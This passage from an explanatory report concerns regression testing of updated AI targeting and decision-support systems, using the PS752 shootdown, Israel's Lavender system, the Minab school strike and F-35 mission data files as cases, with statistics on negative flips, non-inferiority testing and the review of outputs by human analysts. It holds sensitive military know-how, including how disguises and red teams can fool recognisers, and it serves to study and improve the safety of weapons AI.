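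Two Canadian bodies examined this explanation. Fifty-five of the dead were Canadian citizens, and Canada was seeking reparations from Iran, so the Canadian government was not neutral. It also relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check. But Iran was investigating its own armed forces and did not release evidence to support its version.

Speaking for Canada's Transportation Safety Board in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called the misalignment "a plausible explanation". But they said Iran had not explained how it came about, what anyone had done to check the calibration, or how well trained the operator was. The board also disagreed with Iran's investigators, who had treated military activities as outside their remit.

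In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of officials also thought that a misalignment was likely, but they doubted that the 100-metre move had caused it. The unit would probably have driven that distance under its own power, and such systems do not normally need recalibration after that. However, crews usually switch the system off before a trailer carries it to a new site, and it can then lose its orientation. The unit had arrived west of Tehran around midnight, so the error may have dated from then, but the team could not confirm this.

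The Canadian officials also found it hard to believe that a unit on high alert had spent more than an hour on standby. This matters for testing because it affects how long the crew and their commanders had to find the fault. If the radar was working, they had several opportunities, because eight other aircraft took off from the same airport between Iran's missile launch and the disaster, and each would have appeared in the wrong place. Comparing the displayed position of any one of them with its position on a civilian radar would have revealed the error at once. If the radar was off until 06:07, they had only a few minutes to make that comparison.

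Even a badly aligned unit should not have fired. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada explained that the misalignment would have changed the airliner's apparent direction but not its apparent speed or climb. A cruise missile on its way to a target does not climb like an airliner. The experts did not know how precisely this model showed altitude to the operator, and its friend-or-foe equipment may have been incompatible with civilian transponders. They suggested that the operator may have fixed his attention on the sector that seemed to face Iraq. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

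In this case, somebody probably changed a setting, or left it wrong after moving the radar. The software was the same as before, so no test tied to new releases would have caught the fault. A short check after every move, in which the crew point the radar at something whose position they already know, could have caught it. The public does not know whether Iran's crews had such a procedure. If they did, somebody skipped it or did it badly, and the remaining safeguards should have come from the command centre.

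### Lavender in Gaza, from 2023

The Gaza case comes closest to a simple change of threshold, but its basic facts are the most disputed. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Changing phones or addresses often could raise a person's score.

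The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed with the threshold the army set. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. This was partly a change in the threshold and partly a change in what the system was meant to find. One source said the training data already included some civil defence workers as operatives. A higher threshold would not reliably remove such people, because the model had learned to identify them as operatives.

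About two weeks into the war, according to the same sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then approved its use on a large scale. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But a sample drawn at one threshold cannot establish the error rate at a lower one, which adds names with weaker scores. The checkers would also have missed some mistakes if they used the same loose definition of an operative as the training data.

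By this account, human review was brief. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch an error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if the system had misclassified a male police officer.

Abraham's sources also described a change in how many civilian deaths the army would accept in a strike, which did not affect who counted as a target. In the first weeks, they said, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, 2024) independently found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had usually been much lower. The newspaper also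 reported that the army often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood.

The Israeli military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack and that its forces obeyed the law. But it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous and the system is secret, so outsiders can't check the error rate or see how often anyone changed the threshold. The evidence for the higher limits on civilian deaths is stronger, because two investigations describe them and the military acknowledges a change in its rules.

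If the officers are right, comparing the old and new lists could have caught much of the problem with the broader definition. Staff could have sampled the names added by the lower threshold and looked up those people's jobs. They would soon have found police officers and civil defence workers, and the sources say that people did notice them. Such a comparison would not have flagged the higher civilian limits as a malfunction, because commanders raised them deliberately. A test could only have estimated how many more civilians the higher limits would put at risk.

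### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials reported that more than 160 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible.

In March The New York Times reported that the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry pointed to an American mistake. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite pictures show that it was fenced off from the rest of the site about a decade before the attack. Officers at US Central Command reportedly prepared the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The findings, which officials passed to journalists, did not explain why nobody had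 checked the information against newer pictures.

On that account, the weapon hit the building that planners had chosen, but their description of it was wrong because nobody had updated it after the building's use changed. The error did not require a change to any rule or threshold.

AI's role in this strike is uncertain. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been involved. Officials quoted in March thought human error was a more likely explanation than a fault in the new technology. But old information and an AI system could both have contributed, because software that ranks targets can pass on a mistaken entry without adding its own error, and can also leave people less time to notice the mistake. Early reports did not establish whether Maven had processed this entry or made the mistake harder to catch.

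Rerunning old test cases on new software would probably not have caught the error, because it was in the record used to judge the results. If the test file listed the building as part of the base, both the old and new versions would have nominated it and the test would have counted both answers as correct. Comparing the entry with recent satellite pictures would have had a much better chance of catching the error, because the fence was visible from above. So would a rule that sends an entry back to an analyst to look at the place again when nobody has confirmed it for a certain time.

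## Comparing the old and new versions: regression tests and their statistics

As the outdated record at Minab shows, the answer that a test treats as correct can be wrong. Changes to targeting criteria add another difficulty because they are meant to alter some outputs. If a programmer reorganises an online shop's code without intending to change any totals, the old totals can serve as the correct answers. But when developers retrain a recogniser to find tanks covered in tyres, the old outputs for those tanks are the errors they want to fix. A test that required both versions to agree everywhere would reject a successful update.

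### Deciding which answers should change

Developers can avoid this by writing two lists before the test, one of intended changes and one of forbidden changes. For the tyre update, the first might contain 400 photographs of disguised tanks that the old version missed. The second would contain photographs of objects that the old version classified correctly and the new one must still get right, such as ambulances, school buses, undisguised tanks and lorries carrying old tyres. Most test images will be on neither list. Testers should still compare the versions on these images, but a few new mistakes there need not stop the release.

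*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a civilian system that sorts documents and automatically enforces a list like this. Its owner names the critical classes, and the software blocks any retrained model that scores lower than the current one on any of them, or on a fixed set of test documents that developers never use for training. If the owner names no critical classes, the software releases any model whose training run succeeds. A military version would have the same weakness, since ambulances would get no special protection if a developer forgot to list them.

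The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices describe future updates when they first apply for approval. An update needs a new application if it is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Someone other than the model's developers should also decide the correct answer for each test case, and should label the image before seeing either version's output. Where possible, the label should rest on evidence other than the image itself, such as a photograph taken on the ground. If the labellers cannot agree, testers can count the case separately instead of forcing an answer. Tests of this kind will not flag an army's decision to count civil defence workers as enemy operatives, but the decision would at least appear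 on the list of intended changes, where the person approving the update can see it.

The tests have to cover much more than the update was meant to change. For ordinary software, engineers save time by rerunning only the tests that an edit could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that the standard methods find those tests by tracing which parts of the code depend on the edited lines. Retraining changes weights that many classes share, not lines of code, so rerunning every test is safest.

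### Running both versions on the same cases

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for regression testing after software changes, but the value of such a test depends on how well the old and new versions are compared. Testers first save the old version's exact model, threshold, prompt and surrounding software so that they can run it again. They then run both versions on the same cases and sort the results into four cells: both right, both wrong, corrections (old wrong, new right) and negative flips (old right, new wrong). They examine the negative flips one by one, then repeat the comparison for each subgroup.

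Suppose each version has to decide whether the vehicle in an image is a target. In this invented example, 300 of the 10,000 images show ambulances.

| | All 10,000 images | 300 ambulance images |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,680 | 281 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 2 |
| Corrections | 120 | 1 |
| Negative flips | 120 | 16 |
| Old version's errors | 200 | 3 |
| New version's errors | 200 | 18 |

Both versions make 200 errors on the 10,000 images, so a report that gave only accuracy would show 98 per cent for each. But the new version treats 18 of the 300 ambulances as targets, up from 3, which raises the error rate for ambulances from 1 to 6 per cent. The total number of errors stays the same because errors on the other 9,700 images fall from 197 to 182.

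Could the 16 negative flips among the ambulances be bad luck? McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the 283 ambulance images on which the versions were both right or both wrong. If the update had made no real difference to accuracy on ambulances, each of the other 17 would be as likely to be a correction as a negative flip, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

(negative flips − corrections)² ÷ (negative flips + corrections) = (16 − 1)² ÷ 17 ≈ 13.2

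When there is no real difference between the versions, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so 13.2 is strong evidence that the new version is worse on ambulances. For all 10,000 images together, the figure is zero.

The 3.84 limit relies on an approximation that becomes poor when fewer than 20 cases differ. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which includes the formula in an appendix, then works out the coin-toss probabilities directly. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 1, in either direction, has a probability of about 1 in 3,600. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant called mid-p, which gives half weight to the observed result. Mid-p gives a probability of about 1 in 6,900, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here.

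McNemar's test uses only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong, so it can also save labelling work. When the answer is yes or no, testers can run both versions on a large collection of unlabelled images and ask people to label only those on which the versions disagree. In the example, people would label 240 images instead of 10,000. The labellers should not know which version gave which answer. This method cannot find the 80 images that both versions get wrong, so it measures the effect of the change but not the accuracy of either version.

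Real updates can also replace some errors with others while the total barely changes. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, compared ways of selecting the final boxes from the candidates proposed by one person detector. In 319 crowd photographs containing 7,246 labelled people, two of these methods found 6,004 and 6,002 people. But the first found 154 people whom the second missed, and the second found 152 whom the first missed. The detector was the same throughout, so testing it alone would have shown no change.

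Retraining alone can cause many flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which defined negative flips for image classifiers, compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If corrections and negative flips were equally common, replacing one network with the other would produce about 5.2 per cent negative flips. In the chemistry experiments in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retraining on a fresh random draw from the same data changed 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of individual predictions, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, this was more than the change in any average score.

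Testers can get a baseline for this effect by retraining the old version on its old data and counting the flips, which shows how many to expect from retraining alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, a comparison of two sets of answers from the same model. It also uses deliberate changes with known effects to confirm that the test can detect a real difference. For a targeting system, testers might deliberately train a bad version without any ambulance pictures and see whether their test detects the problem. Even flips caused by random variation can put an ambulance in danger.

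### How much worsening to allow

McNemar's test can show that a difference is probably real, but finding no difference does not mean an update is safe. If the test file contained only 30 ambulances, with two negative flips and no corrections, the exact test would give a probability of 50 per cent, which would not suggest a real difference, even though nearly 7 per cent of the ambulances had flipped.

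Medical researchers deal with this through non-inferiority testing, which reverses the burden of proof. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, the test assumes that the new version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, and the data have to disprove this. The margin is the largest worsening the responsible authority will allow. It has to be fixed before testing, because someone who knows the results can easily choose a margin that they satisfy.

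*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how much the burden of proof matters. In its example, an update lowers performance by 0.20 when the allowed worsening is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects excessive harm has about a 56 per cent chance of releasing it. A rule that releases the update only if the test shows the harm to be within the limit has about a 0.08 per cent chance. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that measurement errors are normally distributed, but in general a small or noisy test widens the gap by making the lenient rule easier to pass and the strict one harder.

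Testing against a strict limit requires a lot of data, especially when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* × *p* is about 3. This is the basis of the rule of three: if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. If there are no negative flips among 300 ambulances, the rate is probably below 1 per cent. One flip would raise that bound to about 1.6 per cent, so if the limit were 1 per cent, the new version could pass a test on 300 ambulances only with no flips.

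To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition missions in 2003, and ruling out a rate that high in advance would have taken about 60,000 independent simulated missions without a mistake. Gathering enough realistic cases would also be difficult, since few armed forces are likely to have pictures of 30,000 different ambulances. An honest test report would therefore state the bound the test reached, such as "below 1 per cent", and not just that no failures occurred.

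A strict rule also rejects good updates. *BRIDGE* (2026) tests rules for accepting model updates on past clinical data and treats 0.5 percentage points as the smallest worthwhile improvement. Between 34 and 57 per cent of the updates that a naive rule accepted improved the model by no more than that. The stricter BRIDGE rule accepted only 34 to 80 per cent as many worthwhile updates as the naive rule. In a war, rejecting a good update means that the old version keeps missing disguised tanks. Commanders and their legal advisers have to decide how to balance that against the risk to ambulances, and they can use the statistics only to estimate the likely consequences of each choice.

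### Many subgroups and dependent images

The more subgroups testers examine, the more likely they are to find an apparent problem by chance. If nothing has changed and they test 20 independent subgroups at the 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this with established methods and applies them to every comparison, not just those a user chooses to report. One of these methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The ambulance result, at about 0.03 per cent, would still be significant.

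Such a correction is risky if the release rule blocks an update only when a test detects harm. The correction demands stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup, so, as *Certifying Model Upgrades* points out, harmful updates become easier to release. A rule that requires evidence of safety in every subgroup avoids this problem. An update that harms ambulances can then be released only if the ambulance test wrongly passes it, however many other subgroups there are. But this rule also makes safe updates more likely to be rejected. If a safe version has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12 per cent chance of passing them all. That is a reason to keep the list of forbidden changes fairly short and to collect many images for each class on it.

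All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent, and images from military sensors often are not. The 300 ambulance pictures in the example might show only ten ambulances, each filmed for a second or two. If all 16 negative flips came from a single ambulance parked at an odd angle, they would amount to one failure, and the figure of 13.2 would greatly overstate the evidence. Similarly, a camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but those frames are not 30,000 independent trials.

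One remedy is to treat each vehicle or each flight as the unit of analysis. In the bootstrap, testers draw many random samples from their results to see how much the answer varies. When images are dependent, they draw whole videos instead of single frames. Zhou and Jia did this with 223 frames from seven videos, and warned that seven is too few for much confidence in the resulting range. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts non-inferiority testing to data grouped in this way. Testers can also be overconfident for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

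### Tests for rules, images and language models

For written rules, programmers concentrate on values close to a limit, where an edited rule is most likely to go wrong. If the speed threshold for threats falls from 400 to 300 knots, testers would try 299, 300 and 301 knots to see whether the rule means "at least 300" or "more than 300". They would also try 399, 400 and 401, in case some other part of the software still uses the old limit. A track with no speed reading is also worth testing. Software that compares two sets of written rules can cover every possible input, but boundary tests check whether the running system applies the rule as written. For example, a boundary test would catch a sensor that reported speed in kilometres per hour instead of knots, which the logical comparison would miss.

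The same idea works when a recogniser's threshold has changed, so testers should spend most of their effort on objects that score between the old and new thresholds.

Testers can also alter a picture in a way that should not change the image recogniser's answer, such as darkening or slightly rotating a picture of an ambulance. For the tyre update, they could digitally add tyres to pictures of lorries, buses and ambulances, and count how many each version now treats as tanks. This checks whether the new model has learned to recognise tyres instead of tanks, and nobody has to label the new pictures because the vehicles are the same. However, a model may react to traces of the editing, and a model that called every vehicle a lorry would pass the test. Accidental variations also do not cover an enemy who searches for ways to fool the system. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure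 Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats lost resistance to such manipulation as a separate kind of regression, which ordinary accuracy tests do not measure.

Tests of language models need repeated runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to the old and new versions of two small models, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Llama became reliably worse on 10.3 per cent of the questions and Qwen on 12.7 per cent. Cacioli checked these counts by shuffling the version labels at random, and found that Llama's was higher than chance would explain but Qwen's was not. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over to a system like Maven.

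The comparison with single runs is perhaps more useful to testers. For Llama, 425 questions showed a reliable change over repeated runs, but a single run of each version missed 179 of them. The single runs also showed 329 changes, of which 83 were probably noise. Llama got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen did the opposite, so testers can't assume that the next update will harm the same subgroup as the last one.

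Cacioli found that three runs per question were enough for a fairly reliable score, but detecting rare omissions takes many more. Suppose a model leaves a clinic out of its summary of a building in 5 per cent of runs. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the omission at least once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated runs can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to reduce variation between runs. In a targeting system, doing so would also mean testing a different configuration from the one analysts use.

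Testers also have to decide what counts as a mistake when two good summaries can use different words. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases that software reruns whenever the model, prompt templates, search method or main documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, and do not require identical text. For targeting, one constraint might be that a summary must mention any medical use of the building recorded in the source documents.

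Checking more than one quality is worthwhile. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compares versions of code-writing models on correctness, code quality and speed, and reports that retraining with examples from other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12 per cent. Edited prompts need the same paired comparison as new models. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks answers through successive revisions of a prompt and notes that recoveries and regressions can offset each other, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

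### Reducing negative flips, and what it costs

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues used focal distillation, which rewards the new model for correct answers, as ordinary training does, but also penalizes it for departing from the old model's scores. In their main experiments, the penalty was six times as heavy for images the old model had classified correctly, so training put less weight on matching the old model's mistakes. They also tried replacing each version with a group of 16 networks whose answers were averaged.

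*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* deals with updates that add new classes. Its method adds a bonus to each new class's score during training and removes it afterwards. Because the old classes get no bonus, the model learns to separate them more clearly. This can make the new classes harder to recognise, so the method also copies correct answers from a second model trained on all the classes in the normal way. The paper tests two variants, which differ in how they measure the distance between models.

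| Method | Update | Negative flips | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Same data, trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Groups of 16 networks (Yan and colleagues) | Same data, trained again | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% |
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | 500 classes added | 8.05% → 7.07% | 23.65% → 24.14% (old classes only) |
| First variant (*Margin Preserving Training*) | 500 classes added | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% |
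| Second variant (*Margin Preserving Training*) | 500 classes added | 9.15% → 6.02% | 32.88% → 34.12% |

In each row, the figures before the arrow are for a new model trained without the method. Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips when the training data stayed the same, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped much less when the update added classes, which is closer to what happens when an enemy invents a disguise. The groups of networks did best but needed about 16 times as many weights, which may be too many for a computer inside a munition. With 500 new classes, even the better methods left about 6 per cent negative flips. These tests used photographs of everyday things, so they don't measure how many flips would remain among ambulances seen from a drone.

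*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025), a study at Fujitsu, is closer to the military problem because it used pictures of vehicles collected with security uses in mind. The team had 10,186 car images and a network that sorted them into seven classes. They searched for better values for a few weights that seemed responsible for particular mistakes, instead of retraining the whole network. They tried 66 settings of the method and ran each ten times.

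Nakagawa and colleagues could always protect average accuracy, but they could protect every individual case only when repairing some kinds of mistake. They could repair errors on front and rear views without causing new ones, though the overall improvement was small. They could not do the same for partly hidden vehicles, which they attribute to the many possible sizes and positions of an obstruction. A tank under tyres would fall into this category. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the method typically repaired one image or none. An authority that forbids every negative flip may therefore block the update itself, which is another reason to reserve the absolute ban for a few classes.

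*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) surveys methods, some of which keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's case by case. In targeting, a commander could require both versions to agree before the system nominates anything. That would prevent the update from adding any object to the engagement set, but it would also exclude the disguised tanks, since only the new version finds them.

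It would be better to predict which new answers are likely to be wrong and use the old version only for those, but Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found this difficult. They studied six updates of language models on six sets of questions, and no single warning sign worked throughout. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, they first looked only at those the old model had answered correctly. Among these, the new model's confidence ranked a negative flip as riskier than another answer 82 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Across all the questions in the set, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, and in the field nobody knows in advance which answers the old model got right. Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. This brought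 a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they present, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems.

### When one update follows another

An update can pass every test described here and still contribute to a gradual decline. Suppose the rules allow each new version to be up to 1 percentage point worse on ambulances than the version before. A team that updated its model six times in five days, as Project Maven's did at US Africa Command, could lose almost 6 points in a week without breaking the rule. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred regularly under simple approval policies that did not control their error rate. Comparing each candidate with the first approved version, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would stop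 this drift.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer who submits 14 in turn has a better than even chance of getting one through. Developers who study the failed images and train on them make the problem worse, because the test then measures memorisation of those images. The test therefore needs some cases that developers never see.

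*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) offers a more formal solution for software that keeps changing how it makes decisions. The method sets a limit on the error rate and releases an update only if the upper end of the estimated range is within that limit in every simulated scenario. The chance of ever releasing an update that exceeds the limit stays below a figure chosen at the start, however many updates are proposed. The guarantee applies only to the simulated conditions, so a military user would have to simulate the right ones. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out a related weakness in earlier methods, which control the error rate only if the data keep the same statistical pattern throughout. That is unlikely when an enemy keeps inventing new disguises.

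## Testing with realistic data, human reviewers and monitoring in the field

A new version can outperform the old one on every test case and still attack the wrong targets in the field. The test cases come from an earlier time and from particular places and sensors, so they may no longer resemble the data the system receives. People who work with a decision-support system may also react to the new version in ways that tests on stored images cannot reveal.

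### When the test file does not match the war

Test images become outdated as conditions change. A set collected in summer shows vehicles on dry roads among green trees, but by January the same vehicles may be painted white and surrounded by snow. The old and new versions of the system will probably both make more mistakes in winter, but one may get worse by more than the other, so the version that scored better on the summer images may now be the worse one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists performance that degrades over time among the concerns specific to buying AI.

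Testers can check for this by drawing a random sample of recent sensor images every few weeks, having people label it and repeating the comparison. The sample has to include objects that neither version flagged, because a sample of alarms alone would contain none of the targets the system missed. Between samples, testers can watch for changes in the scores. If 5 per cent of vehicles in the test file scored close to the threshold and 15 per cent of this month's vehicles do, the old results may no longer hold, although testers cannot tell from the shift alone which answers are wrong.

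Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. If developers split the frames of one video between the two, the same lorry on the same road appears in both, and the test partly measures what the model has memorised. Testers can avoid this by keeping all images of certain places and vehicles out of the training data. This can make a very large difference to the test results, as Shaya's radar experiments in unfamiliar landscapes showed.

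Random samples will not supply enough protected objects. If one vehicle in 2,000 is an ambulance, people would have to label about 600,000 vehicles to find 300 ambulances. Testers therefore have to seek them out, by asking local hospitals and aid organisations for photographs or by flying the sensor over borrowed ambulances. They should include whatever people in the area use, such as a pickup truck with a small red cross on one door. Testers can count the ambulances by sensor, time of day and viewing angle to see which conditions have too few examples. If only 20 of the 300 appear at night, the new version could get all 20 right and still have a night-time error rate of up to about 14 per cent. Because testers added ambulances on purpose, the test set has a higher proportion of them than the field does, so testers must use the base rate in the field to estimate what share of alarms will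 be correct.

Enemies change their disguises after seeing which of their vehicles survive, so last month's images are not a fair sample of next month's. Before a new version is released, a red team, a group whose job is to beat the system, can try to fool it with nets, heaters, paint and tyres. If the team needed 40 hours to fool the old version but only three to fool the new one, the update may have introduced a weakness that tests on archived images would not have revealed. Enemies may also disguise weapons as civilian objects, for example by hiding a rocket launcher in a white van. A model retrained to find that van may start to flag ordinary white vans, so the test file should pair each disguised target with several genuine vehicles of the same kind.

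Simulators can supply cases that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, but simulated images often lack the effects of dust, vibration and jamming on a real sensor. Testers can measure the difference by recreating some real flights in the simulator and running the old and new versions on both the recordings and the simulated copies. Suppose the new version makes errors on 6 per cent of real ambulance images but 1 per cent of the simulated copies. Another 10,000 simulated runs would only make the estimate of the simulated error rate more precise. Testers could still use the simulator to find faults, because they can check each one against reality, but not to prove that faults are rare.

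### The F-35's mission data files

Air forces have for decades updated the libraries of radar signals that aircraft use to recognise threats, which are one kind of targeting criteria. In the F-35 fighter, these are called mission data files, and a complete set is a mission data load. When an enemy radar changes its signal, specialists at the US Reprogramming Laboratory write new entries, test the load and release it to squadrons. The files do not fire weapons, but if they mislabel a friendly radar as a missile battery, a pilot may attack it.

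Entries can interfere with one another. If engineers widen the frequency range for one enemy radar, the entry may also begin to match a friendly radar. A proper regression test would therefore replay the old signals together with the new one, many at a time, as an aircraft receives them in combat.

For years the laboratory could not do this fully. In its annual report for fiscal 2017, DOT&E described the laboratory's software tools as cumbersome and its hardware as outdated or incomplete. A year later DOT&E credited the laboratory with creating loads that worked, but found that it lacked the equipment to test and optimise them fully under stressing conditions. DOT&E reported the same shortage in 2019 and 2020, although the programme had improvements under way each time. The laboratory could therefore show that a load worked, but was much less able to show how it would behave in crowded, hostile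 airspace. None of these findings links the shortage to an attack on the wrong object.

The pace of updates made testing harder. The F-35 programme planned to deliver new software every six months, which DOT&E rated as high risk because each release had to include so much. DOT&E later concluded that the process was not working. The programme had 873 unresolved deficiencies at the time of the 2019 report, though that number covers the whole aircraft.

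Test equipment fell behind too. In 2023 DOT&E warned that recording instruments for the test aircraft would not arrive in time, so the programme was buying a temporary substitute that would let squadrons record some data. By the fiscal 2025 report, most of the development test aircraft had new processors, but developers were still writing software for jets with the old ones. A fleet with two kinds of hardware needs a separate comparison for each, because a software version that passes on one may fail on the other.

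That report also distinguishes small, tightly controlled flights, which test new functions and corrections, from trials during large joint exercises, which DOT&E says offer more realistic scenarios. For the update to find tanks covered with tyres, testers could use a controlled flight to check whether the recogniser now finds them, while an exercise would be more likely to reveal problems with lorries, friendly units and busy crews. Simulators also need upkeep. DOT&E said that the F-35's simulator would need accreditation in time for particular software releases.

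Someone who tampered with the laboratory could change how every aircraft identifies radars. DOT&E reported in 2021 that cybersecurity tests had included the laboratory. Tampering with the computers that developers use to retrain a recogniser poses the same risk.

Testers of a retrained recogniser probably need more equipment than the F-35 laboratory had, because engineers cannot read what a recogniser has learned the way they can read the entries in a threat library.

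### Testing people and software together

The errors that matter in a decision-support system are those that remain after people have checked its output. Analysts learn from experience where the software tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

In this invented example, the old version of the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 of them at night. Analysts know this and check night images closely, so they catch 90 per cent of the night errors but only 20 per cent of the daytime ones. That leaves 12 errors. The new version makes 30 errors, 25 of them in daylight. If the analysts keep checking images the same way, about 20 errors get through, which is about 70 per cent more than before, even though the model itself makes 40 per cent fewer.

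Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants in an online game judged simulated products with advice from an AI, and learned which products it got wrong. The researchers then raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. When the new version made mistakes on products where the old one had been reliable, teams did worse than before, despite the higher average accuracy. The researchers propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the earlier table of 10,000 images, the score is 98.8 per cent overall and 94.6 per cent for ambulances.

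The experiment is old and the task was simple, but later work on military decisions gives further reason to test with people. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed volunteers images of possible enemies and civilians and asked whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not trained soldiers, and a real recogniser is much more accurate than random advice, so the effect may differ in size in real operations.

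Reviewers' training also affects how much they rely on an AI's advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If a developer's own engineers act as the reviewers in a test, their results may be a poor guide to how a newly trained crew would perform.

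A useful trial would give working analysts cases with known answers, with the analysts working the same hours and at the same speed as in the field. Testers would plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the analysts catch, as well as how many real targets they reject. Half the group would switch from the old version to the new one without an explanation, and the other half would first see examples of what had changed. If the explanation prevents most of the errors added by the switch, the update needs a briefing more than further training of the model. A second trial a few weeks later would show whether the analysts had adjusted.

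### Silent running, limited release and rollback

Before anyone relies on the new version, engineers can run it beside the old one. Both process the live sensor feed, but analysts see only the old version's output. Engineers record every case where the outputs differ and ask people to label it. This tests the new version on current images without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes.

Silent running can still give misleading results. If a drone's camera turns towards whatever the old version flags, the new version receives no images of the other places it would have pointed the camera. Silent running also cannot measure how analysts respond to the new version, because they never see its results. Collecting enough examples of rare objects also takes a long time. If a system examines 5,000 vehicles a day and one in 2,000 is an ambulance, it would need about four months to encounter 300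 ambulances. Silent running therefore adds to the deliberately collected test file but does not replace it.

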